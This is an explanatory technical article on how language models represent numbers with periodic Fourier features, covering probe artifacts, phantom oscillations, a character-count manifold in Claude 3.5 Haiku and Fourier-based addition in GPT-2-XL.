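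If every tenth number has a high count, the counts repeat every ten, so their Fourier spectrum can have peaks at periods 10, 5 and 2. Fu and colleagues found these peaks in counts of how often the numbers 0 to 999 appear in training text, with no model involved. An embedding that recorded only how common each number is would have the same peaks. But the counts hardly distinguish numbers that end in 3 from numbers that end in 7, and a linear probe on the counts predicted residues no better than chance.

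### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues proved a theorem about the gap between having a spike and having readable residues. Let e(n) be the embedding of the number n, for n from 0 to N − 1, and let T be a period that divides N. At frequency ν, the Fourier transform of the embeddings is

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

The power at period T, together with the shorter periods T/2, T/3 and so on that fit inside it, is

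Φ(T) = ‖F(1/T)‖² + ‖F(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F((T−1)/T)‖²

The theorem has two parts:

- If Φ(T) = 0, no linear probe can classify n modulo T better than chance.
- For any T ≥ 2, any K > 0 and any ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ(T) > K on which no linear classifier has an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

A probe needs some power at period T, but no amount of power guarantees that it will work. The first claim holds exactly for logistic regression, the linear probe that Fu and colleagues used, but not for every linear cut. Suppose three even numbers have the values −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers all have the value 0. Both groups average zero, so Φ(2) = 0, yet a cut at −0.5 sorts five of the six numbers correctly.

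The theorem rests on an identity. Group the numbers by their remainder r, and let μᵣ be the average embedding of each group and μ the average of them all. Then

Φ(T)/N = (1/T) Σ ‖μᵣ − μ‖²

The right-hand side is the average squared distance of the group averages from the overall average, so scatter within the groups does not affect it.

Fu and colleagues give an example in which each embedding is a single number, e(n) = a × (n mod 10) + b × ⌊n/10⌋, where ⌊n/10⌋ is n without its last digit. The example uses the numbers 0 to 999. If a = 5 and b = 0.03, then the number 27 lies at 35.06, 37 at 35.09 and 28 at 40.06. All the numbers that end in 7 fall between 35 and 38, and a probe can easily separate them from the rest. If b is 50 instead, then 27 lies at 135, 28 at 140 and 37 at 185. The numbers run in counting order, and every last digit is spread along the whole line. A linear probe with ten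 classes can cut the line into at most ten stretches, so it gets no more than 10.9% right. Φ(10) is identical in both cases, because changing b shifts all ten group averages by the same amount.

Real embeddings have many dimensions, so direction matters too. Let the matrix B describe how the group averages spread around μ, and let W describe how the numbers spread within their groups. The ratio vᵀBv / vᵀWv compares these two spreads along a direction v. A probe needs directions in which this ratio is large, but Φ(T) fixes only the total size of B. If the averages differ mainly along directions in which the groups are very wide, the groups overlap despite the spike.

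The LSTM's residues were unreadable despite its larger peak because its best ratio was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. The within-group spread was 8,569 times greater in its widest direction than in its narrowest. By the paper's formula, embeddings with the same power spectrum and that much unevenness could differ in best ratio by a factor of up to 77,000.

### What makes last digits readable

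To find out where readable residues come from, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, removing one kind of information at a time. In some runs, they let a number interact with only a few other numbers. In others, they cut the text into short windows. In a third set, they kept the words but replaced the numbers with a run of numbers from other documents. The table gives the probe's score for residues modulo 10, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

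| Training text | Information removed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | Some links between numbers | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | Most links between numbers | 53.0 |
| No two numbers can interact | All links between numbers | 45.0 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Distant context | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | Most context | 51.7 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | All but one neighbouring token | 40.6 |
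| Numbers swapped between texts | Links between numbers and words | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw | Everything except how common each number is | Chance |

The Fourier spikes remained after all of these changes. A score of 85.4 means the probe gets about 87% of last digits right, and 28.8 means about 36%. The drop shows that the words around a number carry much of the information about its last digit, just as "ski" carries information about the month. They do not carry all of it, since the score also fell to 45.0 when each number was surrounded only by words, with no other numbers.

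Word2vec, trained on the same text, scored 29.3. Pairwise co-occurrence therefore gives some digit structure, but a transformer gets more from the same text even when it can use only one number at a time. Karkada and colleagues derive the circle of months from a circulant matrix of these co-occurrences, but no one has yet derived the number code from text in a similar way.

Other residues were harder to read. With unchanged text, the probe scored 96.1 modulo 2 and 63.5 modulo 5, but stayed near chance modulo 3, 7 and 9. The score modulo 5 is lower than the score modulo 10 even though the last digit determines both. A linear probe for residues modulo 5 has to group numbers ending in 2 with those ending in 7, and the embeddings may not allow that even when they separate all ten endings.

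Architecture mattered as much as data. Two modern recurrent models, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored 77.8 and 76.7 modulo 10, so recurrence does not explain the LSTM's failure. A shallower LSTM failed in the same way. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections to the LSTM, like those that give a transformer its residual stream, its score rose from chance to 39. The connections also cut the unevenness of the within-group spread from 8,569 to 1,048.

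The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns training errors into weight changes, had a smaller effect. The transformer scored 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW. Mamba-2 scored higher with AdamW (80.1) than with Muon (76.7).

Fu and colleagues also trained two of these transformers further on addition. The one pretrained on unchanged text learned six-digit and nine-digit sums faster than the one pretrained on randomly drawn numbers. Readable residues may not explain the difference, because random numbers also remove everything else a model could learn about numbers from context. Copying only the embeddings into an untrained model is a more direct test.

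### What training on addition alone produces

Fu and colleagues next trained transformers only on addition, and the results depended on how the tokenizer split the numbers. The Llama 3 tokenizer splits long numbers into tokens of up to three digits. To add 745,300 and 612,900, a model must compute 300 + 900 = 1,200, write 200 and carry 1. Then 745 + 612 + 1 = 1,358, so it writes 358 and carries 1. The answer is 1,358,200. Each three-digit token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, so ordinary addition of long numbers contains modular addition. Since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, features with those periods are useful for computing these sums.

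In models trained on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, the spikes appeared at these periods with both optimizers, and linear probes recovered the residues almost perfectly. A circular probe predicted the last digit correctly for 84% of held-out numbers.

When every number and every answer fits in one token, no sum wraps around. Sums up to 999 are the same modulo 1,000 as they are modulo 1,111. Models trained on these sums had spikes at unrelated frequencies that changed with the optimizer and the random seed, and the circular probe scored 11%, about chance. To check that tokenization was the cause, Fu and colleagues used six-digit addition throughout and changed only the tokenizer. The periodic features appeared with three-digit tokens but not with six-digit tokens.

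The number base determines which periods appear. In models trained on six-digit sums in base 10, probes could recover residues modulo 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they could recover residues modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes in the frequency spectrum fell at arbitrary frequencies, and the probes performed at chance.

Fu and colleagues explain the base-16 result with the Chinese remainder theorem. A remainder modulo 10 is equivalent to a pair of remainders modulo 2 and 5, so 7 corresponds to the pair (1, 2), and a model can add the two parts separately. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 the same way, but 16 does not split, because any two smaller factors greater than 1 are both even. This cannot be the whole explanation, because toy networks learn circles for addition modulo 59 and 113, which are prime and so do not split. Testing base 9, which does not split, and base 12, which splits into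 3 and 4, would show whether the theorem predicts when readable residues appear.

### How text training differs from toy training

Toy networks are trained only to do modular addition, and circles are an efficient solution, though not the only one. Storan and colleagues point out that language models instead train on text whose statistics happen to have a similar symmetry. Both kinds of training can produce sines and cosines. A toy network's random starting weights determine which periods it learns, whereas decimal notation favours the same periods in every language model.

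The features also seem to develop more gradually than in grokking. Fu and colleagues tracked a transformer's spikes and probe scores during training on text, and both rose smoothly from the start. In grokking, by their account, structured representations appear abruptly.

In grokking, the circles have already formed by the time accuracy on new sums jumps, so that contrast is too strong. To track the circles' growth, Nanda and colleagues measured the loss after keeping only the frequencies the network uses, and again after removing only those frequencies. Both losses changed steadily before the jump.

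Text training lacks the long delay between fitting the training examples and getting new ones right. One explanation is that the toy network of Nanda and colleagues was trained on the same 3,800 or so sums thousands of times, while the language models of Fu and colleagues were trained on their text about once. The addition-only runs fit this explanation. Accuracy on nine-digit addition, which has far too many possible sums to memorise, improved smoothly. Single-token addition had about 500,000 sums, repeated roughly 1,000 times. Accuracy jumped late in one of its two AdamW runs, and the other never learned to answer new sums.

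## When is a circle or a periodic pattern an artifact?

Researchers looking in a language model for the circles found in a toy network can find waves and loops even where nothing repeats. For example, Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts waves for historical years. Some of these patterns are present in the activations but come from a quantity that runs from low to high. Others come from the fitting procedure and would appear in random data too.

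### Waves from data along a line

Researchers met this problem long before language models. Kendall described horseshoe-shaped plots in 1970 while putting archaeological finds in date order, and psychologists know the same shape as the Guttman effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explained it using votes in the US House of Representatives. They measured how often each pair of 401 members disagreed in 669 votes and turned this into a dissimilarity that rises more slowly as disagreement grows. They then applied multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that places items so that their distances match given dissimilarities, and each party formed a horseshoe.

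Diaconis and colleagues proved that members spaced evenly along a left–right line would produce this shape. The first coordinate follows a sine for a little more than half a wave, and the second follows a cosine for about one full wave. With exact distances between all pairs, the same method would return a straight line, so the bend comes from the dissimilarity levelling off. The order along the horseshoe is still informative. In the House data, it mostly agreed with a campaign group's ratings of how liberal each member was.

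In neuroscience, Shinn (2023) called such waves phantom oscillations. In a commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that PCA gives wave-shaped components for any signal that changes smoothly over time or space. Very different data sets can therefore have similar components, and a plot of one component against another often has a shape that looks meaningful.

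### Twenty points that never repeat

An example with 20 points shows how a line can turn into a loop. Each point is one step of length 1 from the previous point, and each step is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. By Pythagoras, points i and j are √|i − j| apart, so neighbours are 1 apart, points 1 and 5 are 2 apart, and points 1 and 20 are 4.4 apart. Points further apart in the sequence are less alike, and the path never turns back toward its start.

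PCA uses the inner products between the points, after subtracting their average. Apart from that subtraction, the inverse of the matrix of inner products does something simple to a list of 20 values: it doubles each value and subtracts the two beside it. For a cosine wave that has angle a at one point and advances by h per point, this gives

2cos(a) − cos(a − h) − cos(a + h) = (2 − 2cos h) cos(a)

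The wave comes back multiplied by a constant, so it is an eigenvector. The two end points have only one neighbour each, and the rule works there only if a whole number of half-waves fits the sequence. With k half-waves, h is 9° × k, and point t has a coordinate on component k proportional to

cos(9° × k(t − ½))

The variance of component k is proportional to 1/(2 − 2cos h).

| Component | Half-waves | Period, in points | Share of variance |
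|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 61.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 15.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 13.3 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 3.9% |

Plotting component 1 against component 2 gives an arch with points 1 and 20 at its tips. Plotting component 2 against component 3 gives a curve that crosses itself, with points 4 to 17 forming a closed loop. Points 4 and 17 are 0.11 apart in that plot, closer than the neighbours 4 and 5 (0.43), but they are 3.6 apart in the full space. Component 1 changes steadily along the sequence, so a plot of all three components looks like a turn of a helix.

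*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) showed that a random walk in many dimensions does the same, because random steps there are nearly perpendicular to each other. For a long walk, principal component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which gives 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. In a simulation of 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plots closely matched the predicted curves.

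The components of a real cycle, such as the months, come in pairs that share a period and have similar eigenvalues. In the 20-point example, by contrast, no two components share a period, and the first has four times the variance of the second. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes this pattern as the signature of phantom oscillations, in which each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies explain more variance.

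Phantom periods also depend on how many points the researcher includes. If the 20 points were the numbers 0 to 19, component 4 would have a period of 10 and could be mistaken for a code for the last digit. With 30 numbers, its period would be 15. The spikes that Fu and colleagues found in number embeddings at periods 2, 5 and 10 are not phantom periods. Smooth data has most of its power at the longest periods and steadily less at shorter ones, so it does not produce an isolated peak at period 10.

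### Circles that come from the fit

A linear probe can produce a circle that is not in the activations at all. Suppose a researcher averages a model's activations for each of the twelve months and wants a linear map that sends the averages to twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. Write the averages as the rows of a 12 × d matrix X and the target points as the rows of a 12 × 2 matrix Y. The researcher needs a matrix W such that

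XW = Y

Each column of W has d unknown values, usually thousands, and has to satisfy only twelve equations. If the twelve averages are linearly independent, there is an exact solution for any target positions Y. Unrelated vectors in so many dimensions are almost always linearly independent. The months will then fit a circle perfectly in calendar order, alphabetical order or any other order, and they will fit the outline of a star equally well.

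Leaving out one month exposes the problem. Suppose the averages are twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length, unrelated to the calendar. A least-squares map fitted to eleven of them, using the smallest weights that work, sends the twelfth to the average of the other eleven targets. That point is one-eleventh of the way from the centre of the circle to its edge, on the opposite side from the month's correct position. The missing month can land near its correct position only if the other eleven carry information about that position.

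A linear probe can overfit even when trained on thousands of examples. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) trained linear probes on 4,000 tokens to predict how deeply a token is nested inside brackets, using Gemma 2 2B and 9B (2024) and Qwen3 4B. The probes were at least 99% accurate on the training tokens but only 53–57% accurate on new ones, where chance is about 9%.

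Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to compare a circle with other shapes on unseen data. Supervised multidimensional scaling starts from the labels. The researcher picks a shape, such as a line, a circle or a set of separate clusters, and a formula gives the distance between any two labels on it. For a circle, two dates that are a fraction δ of a year apart, counted the shorter way round, have a distance of 2 sin(πδ). The method places the labels at these distances, fits a linear map from the activations to the placed points, and applies the map to new examples. The error, called stress, is a sum over all pairs of examples:

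S = Σ (distance after mapping − distance on the shape)² / Σ (distance on the shape)²

They report −log S, so a higher score means a better fit.

The prompts describe three people, give a date for each, and ask, for example, who was the first to take a bus. The control uses shuffled labels, which should remove any shape. The table shows the scores with real labels and then with shuffled ones, for instruction-tuned versions of three models from 2024.

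| Label | Best shape | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | Circle | 1.93 / 1.00 | 2.93 / 0.86 | 2.37 / 0.81 |
| Season of the date | Clusters | 5.51 / 1.00 | 8.16 / 0.96 | 7.17 / 0.86 |
| Length of an event | Logarithmic line | 3.00 / 0.51 | 2.60 / 0.52 | 2.50 / 0.45 |
| Time of day | Circle (semicircle in Gemma) | 1.21 / 0.99 | 1.04 / 0.98 | 1.15 / 0.68 |

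The circle for dates scores well above its control, so the method did not create it. In Qwen, the circle for time of day beats chance by only 0.07. Yet when Tiblias and colleagues resampled the data 500 times, the circle fit time of day statistically significantly better than the other shapes did. A shape can reliably fit better than the others tested and still fit badly. They did find a clear circle at the token that states the time, but not at the last token of the prompt. They suggest that the two times mentioned in each of these prompts interfere with each other.

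The control also shows that scores are not directly comparable across shapes. Shuffled labels score about 1 on a circle and about 0.5 on a logarithmic line, so a score of 1 is not evidence for a circle. Tiblias and colleagues shuffled labels only for the shape that fit the real labels best. A stricter control would repeat the whole search, over every shape and layer, with shuffled labels.

Different shapes often scored nearly the same. For dates in Llama 3.2 3B, the circle scored 2.27 in the resampled data and a semicircle scored 2.15. The semicircle puts 1 January and 31 December at opposite ends, so the evidence that the year closes into a loop is the 0.12 difference between these scores. When months were labelled only as warm or cold, every shape that separates the two groups got exactly the same score, because two clusters have no order. Weekdays pose a milder version of this problem,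 since seven separate clusters can lie around a circle without any continuous curve between them.

### What averages and choices can hide

Many plots show only the average activation for each class, which hides the spread within the class. Such a plot can show a circle even when the class can't be read from single examples, just as a Fourier spike can appear without readable residues. Suppose the averages for the twelve months lie on a circle of radius 1, and single examples scatter around them with a standard deviation of 3 in each direction. An average of 400 examples has a standard error of only 0.15 in each direction, so the plot shows a neat circle. But neighbouring months are about 0.52 apart, which is small compared with the scatter, so a single example gives almost no indication of its month.

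An average can also fall where no single example does. A model might represent only the four seasons and place a late-March date sometimes with winter and sometimes with spring. The averages for each date would then shift gradually from one season to the next across the year. A plot of all 365 averages could look like a continuous loop, even though the model has only four clusters.

Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that averages may not describe individual tokens. In their bracket data, one component accounted for over 90% of the variance between the averages, which they take as a sign that the model represents depth along a single curve. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, and the average for depth 0 was an outlier. A single outlier can put most of the variance in one component, regardless of how the other averages are ordered.

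Choosing what to plot can mislead in a similar way. Ten components make 45 pairs, and Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a researcher can look at 1,170 plots of the same words. A pattern that appears by chance once in a thousand plots will probably appear in at least one of them. Looking for an expected period can mislead too, since a researcher who looks for a period of 10 in the 20-point example will find it in component 4. Researchers can address both problems by choosing the components, layers and periods on one part of the data and testing them on another.

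Some methods build the expected pattern into the search. One is jPCA, a variant of PCA that looks for rotations in neural recordings. Dyer and Kording cite a study in which it found rotations that did not exist.

### A rippled curve that a model uses

Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) represents the number of characters in a line along a curve that looks periodic, although the count has no cycle. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the model decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. The counts in their data run from 1 to 150.

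The researchers averaged the activations for each count after an early layer and applied PCA. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and in the first three, the 150 averages formed a twisting curve like a helix. Standard fits would have supported two wrong conclusions about this curve. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which suggests a straight line. Sines and cosines explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible, and this close fit suggests a cyclic code.

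The ripples come from packing many values into few dimensions. The model's code for 42 has to be similar to those for 41 and 43, but not to those for 60 or 100. With 150 dimensions, the similarity could fall to zero a few counts away and stay there, but six dimensions are too few for that.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the best compromise using points around a circle, which avoids special treatment of the two ends. As with the matrix for the months, the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix are then waves. The best version in a few dimensions keeps the waves with the largest eigenvalues, which are the slowest ones. Suppose five dimensions are available, enough for a constant and two waves with a cosine and a sine each. If the desired peak is extremely narrow, all the waves have equal weight, and the similarity of two points separated by an angle φ is

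(1 + 2cos φ + 2cos 2φ) / 5

| Angle φ | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

Gurnee and colleagues found that as two counts get further apart, the similarity between Haiku's representations of them falls below zero and then rises again. Engineers call this ringing. It also appeared in a simulation where 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted their near neighbours and repelled the rest. In three dimensions, the simulated curve looked like the seam of a baseball. Other researchers have found that shape for colours, dates and the years of the twentieth century.

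To test whether Haiku uses the curve, researchers first removed the subspace containing the curve from one early layer. Compared with removing a random subspace of the same size, this made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues then changed the model's representation of the count directly. In one prompt with 50-character lines, the current line has 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its full stop, so the model starts a new line. They subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count, which should make the word fit if the new count is low enough. The swap changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions of the curve.

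They also found attention heads that use the curve to compare the current count with the line width, which the model stores at the previous line break. Before a head processes them, the vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. The head's weights rotate one curve against the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width and the similarity rises to nearly 1. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the line is almost full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their combined output gives the number of characters left.

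This would not work with a code on a straight line. A linear map can only stretch or shift such a code, and comparing a count with a width would mean multiplying them, which gives no peak where they are close. The rotation resembles the last step of the Clock algorithm, which matches angles, but the quantity here has no modulus. Finding a rotation in a language model is therefore not enough to show that the model does modular arithmetic.

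The character counts are also a reason not to dismiss a pattern just because it has a statistical explanation. Word co-occurrence can explain the circle of months, and a limited number of dimensions can explain the ripples in Haiku. We can't tell from either explanation what later layers do with the result, and training can build on any structure that helps prediction.

Kitouni and colleagues trained small networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The embeddings of these numbers formed a helix, and the researchers asked whether it was an artifact. Keeping only the first few components preserved most of the accuracy. This shows that the components matter, but a smooth line would pass the same test, because its first components also hold most of its information. The separation of even and odd proton numbers in the plot is better evidence against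 an artifact, because a smooth curve would not alternate at every step. Lengthening the helix also shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, so its shape affected the output.

Bassi and Tomar looked for curves like the one in Haiku in their three open models and reported them for bracket depth and for columns in tables. They found no coherent curve for the order of magnitude of numbers in web text, although a probe could partly predict the order of magnitude.

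### The checks, in order

The checks below run from the cheapest to the most demanding. Each one leaves open an explanation that a later one can address.

| Check | What it rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Test the fit on values left out of it | A map flexible enough to fit any targets | A smooth line, because a missing value lies between its neighbours |
| Repeat the search with shuffled labels | A score that the method would give to any data | A smooth line, because shuffling destroys its order too |
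| Fit lines, arches and other non-periodic curves | Waves that come from smooth variation | A real cycle that the model ignores |
| Ablate the subspace, and random ones of the same size | Damage that any removal would cause | A model that uses the information but not the circle |
| Change the code and predict the new output | A structure that the model ignores or uses in some other way | Another procedure that predicts the same output |

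The held-out values should include whole classes, because a probe fitted on some examples of "May" can place new ones correctly by memorising where May goes. For numbers, holding out a whole range is a stricter test. If the period of 10 is real, a probe fitted on 0 to 79 should also place 80 to 99 correctly, but there is no reason to expect that of a smooth curve fitted to the lower numbers.

Shuffled labels give a baseline for the whole procedure, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix study includes a similar randomised control. But a smooth line passes this check and can pass the first check too, so detecting phantom oscillations depends on comparing the periodic fit with non-periodic ones. The non-periodic fits should have as many adjustable parameters as the periodic fit. Otherwise, the periodic fit may match the data better only because it is more flexible.

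Random subspaces can be too weak a control. Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the subspaces they had found in Llama 3.2 3B, and accuracy fell even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. However, a model's activity is concentrated in a small part of its space, which a random subspace mostly misses, so directions with as much variance as the circle would make a fairer comparison.

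The damage should also appear in the model's own output. Bassi and Tomar replaced the three main directions of each curve with those from a token with a different label. This reduced their probes' accuracy at least 28 times as much as replacing random directions. But the probes read the label from those directions, so their failure shows where the information is, not whether the model uses it, as Bassi and Tomar note.

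An intervention is most informative where a circle and a line predict different outputs. Moving one step past December should give January if the model uses a circle, whereas a line predicts no particular month there. For numbers, moving the last digit of 29 one step forward on its circle should give 20, while moving 29 slightly up a line that represents size should give 30.

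## How do periodic features help a model add?

With features of periods 2, 5 and 10, a model can work out that 15 + 93 ends in 8, but not whether the answer is 98, 108 or 118. That is enough for addition modulo 10, where the last digit is the whole answer, but ordinary addition also needs a way to tell apart numbers with the same last digit, such as a rough estimate of size. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that GPT-2-XL (2019), after further training on sums, combines a size estimate with remainders after division.

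The waves in the toy networks don't have separate roles like this. Every wave in the modulo-113 network repeats only after all 113 numbers, so each one helps to distinguish all the answers. A language model could in principle add small numbers the same way, using a modulus larger than any sum it needs to compute. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 don't allow this, because any combination of them repeats every ten numbers.

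### From a rough guess to 108

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2-XL, a pretrained model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on addition questions in five different wordings, such as "Put together 15 and 93". Each number being added was at most 260, because GPT-2's largest single-token number is 520 and the researchers wanted every answer to fit in one token. After training on 27,400 questions, the model answered 99.74% of new ones correctly.

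Zhou and colleagues followed the computation with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer to get the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was rarely right but often within 10 of the correct one. They take this gradual improvement as a sign that the model calculates, since a memorised sum should appear all at once. The evidence is only suggestive, because several partial memories could also combine over many layers to produce the right answer.

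They then applied the unembedding matrix to what each attention or MLP layer adds to the residual stream, to see which numbers the layer makes more likely. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the scores of even numbers. In the attention output of layer 40, the largest waves have periods 5 and 10, and the MLP in layer 45 raises the scores of numbers with the right residue modulo 10. Most MLP layers also raise the scores of numbers near 108. Zhou and colleagues call raising the scores of numbers near the answer "approximation" and raising the scores of all numbers with the right residue "classification".

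The scores from the last 15 layers, averaged over all test questions, have Fourier spikes near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2.5 repeats exactly twice in five numbers, so, like a wave of period 5, it depends only on the residue modulo 5. Unlike the attention layers, the MLP layers also have strong waves with periods above 10. Questions with the plus sign after both numbers gave similar results.

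These spikes are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and unembedding, and its number embeddings already have spikes at these periods. So even random activity multiplied by that matrix would tend to produce scores with the same spikes. To help with addition, the waves must also peak at the right answer.

For 15 + 93, Zhou and colleagues added up the five largest waves in the final scores, and the sum was highest at 108, the correct answer. The table shows how this can work with five invented waves of equal height that all peak at 108. The slow waves have periods 520 and 52, and the fast ones have periods 10, 5 and 2.

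| Candidate answer | Slow waves | Fast waves | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 (right) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 107 or 109 | 1.99 | 0.12 | 2.11 |
| 106 or 110 | 1.97 | 0.50 | 2.47 |
| 103 or 113 | 1.82 | −1.00 | 0.82 |
| 98 or 118 | 1.35 | 3.00 | 4.35 |
| 58 or 158 | 1.79 | 3.00 | 4.79 |
| 8 or 208 | 1.24 | 3.00 | 4.24 |

The fast waves give 108 a much higher score than its neighbours, but they give the same score to all numbers ending in 8. The slow waves separate 108 from those other numbers, although on their own they barely separate it from 107 and 109.

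Neither part has to be precise. If the slow waves peaked at 111 instead of 108, the nearest number ending in 8 would still be 108, so the size estimate can be off by almost 5. This tolerance matters because neighbouring numbers are only 0.7° apart on the wave of period 520. When Zhou and colleagues kept only that wave in the layers' outputs, more than 96% of the answers were wrong, but they clustered around the right ones in a bell curve. With only the wave of period 2, the model got the answer's parity (odd or even) right 99.59% of the time.

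### Filtering out the slow or fast waves

To test whether the model needs both kinds of wave, the researchers removed one kind at a time. Let x be the output of an attention or MLP layer, W the unembedding matrix restricted to numbers, and Fₖ the Fourier transform at frequency k. The filter replaces x with the vector y that solves

minimise ‖x − y‖²  subject to  FₖWy = 0 for every removed frequency k

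The scores that y contributes then contain no wave at the removed frequencies, and y is otherwise as close to x as possible. The frequency k is the number of complete waves in a stretch of 520 numbers, and the researchers set the boundary between slow and fast waves at k = 50, a period of 10.4. A low-pass filter removes the fast waves, including those of periods 2, 5 and 10, and a high-pass filter removes the slow ones.

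They applied the filters to all the MLP layers, all the attention layers, or both. The table gives the model's accuracy, which was 99.7% without a filter.

| Waves removed | From MLP layers | From attention layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (size) | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Fast (residues) | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

Removing slow waves lowers accuracy most in the MLP layers, while removing fast waves lowers it most in the attention layers. Zhou and colleagues did not compare these filters with the removal of random directions, but this pattern partly makes up for that. There are about four times as many fast frequencies as slow ones, yet removing all the fast ones from the MLP layers lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, so the amount removed can't by itself explain the large drops elsewhere.

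The model's errors also fit this explanation. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, all the errors were smaller than 6. Both results match the table for 108, where 98 and 158 tie with 108 when only the fast waves remain, and 107 and 109 almost tie with it when only the slow waves remain.

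The attention and MLP layers have overlapping roles. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers alone leaves 78.4% accuracy, but removing them from both leaves 27.1%, so the MLP layers must also carry information about residues. Removing the slow waves from the MLP layers alone leaves 35.9% accuracy, and removing them from both leaves 5.9%. In the first version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues credited approximation to the MLP layers alone, but in the conference version they say that attention contributes. The split between attention and MLP layers may be specific to this model. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report that the MLP layers in GPT-J (2021) do most of the computation that produces the answer.

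The filters show that the model uses periodic features, but not how it combines the residues of 15 and 93 into the residue of 108. A model could produce a wave that peaks at every number ending in 8 either by adding angles or by looking up "5 and 3 give 8".

### What pretrained embeddings contribute

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on the same questions from random starting weights, for 500 passes through the data instead of 50, but it reached only 94.44% accuracy. Neither its embeddings nor its layers' scores had spikes at the fast periods, and every wrong answer was within 2 of the right one. A model that estimates the answer's size well but has no residues to correct the estimate should make errors like these.

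The pretrained model learned its periodic embeddings from ordinary text, so the researchers tested whether those embeddings alone could account for the difference. GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, got 53.95% of new sums right when trained from random weights. The researchers then gave it the pretrained embeddings, kept them fixed during training, and again started all the other weights at random. Accuracy rose to 100% with each of five random seeds, and the model learned much faster. Fourier spikes also appeared in the outputs of most of its layers.

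This transplant shows that the part of pretraining that is useful for this task is already in the embeddings. It does not show that the periodic features are responsible, because the same embeddings also encode the size of each number. Filtering the fast waves out of the embeddings before transplanting them would be a more specific test, and freezing random embeddings would check the effect of freezing itself. The paper reports neither test. If the frozen matrix also served as the unembedding, the transplant itself partly produced the new spikes in the layers' outputs.

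The comparison does not hold for every model. Some of the models that Fu and colleagues trained from scratch on single-token sums did develop waves. OLMo 2 32B, the exception Kadlčík and colleagues found, adds accurately without regular waves in its embeddings. Periodic embeddings can make addition much easier to learn, but a model may be able to add without them.

### Prompted models and errors of ten

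The filter results come from a model that had just been trained on thousands of sums. To test whether ordinary pretrained models do the same, Zhou and colleagues studied GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2023, 2.7 billion parameters) without fine-tuning. Each prompt included four solved examples, because the models could not do the task without them. The scores from the last 15 layers again spiked near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

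The 2024 paper did not apply the filters to these two models, so this result shows that their outputs are periodic but not that the models depend on this. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the evidence on larger models preliminary. Fu and colleagues, including all four people who wrote the 2024 paper, went further and listed it among studies that infer too much from Fourier spikes. That criticism applies more to the prompted models than to the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, where removing the waves changed the answers as predicted. There is now causal evidence in prompted models as well. Kantamneni and Tegmark intervened on periodic features in GPT-J, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports steering a Llama model's answers with features found on addition.

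The other evidence from 2024 is the size of the models' mistakes. In their conference talk, Zhou and colleagues gave the share of errors that were exact multiples of ten:

| Model | Errors that are multiples of ten |
|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93% |
| Phi-2 | 73% |
| PaLM-2 | 87% |
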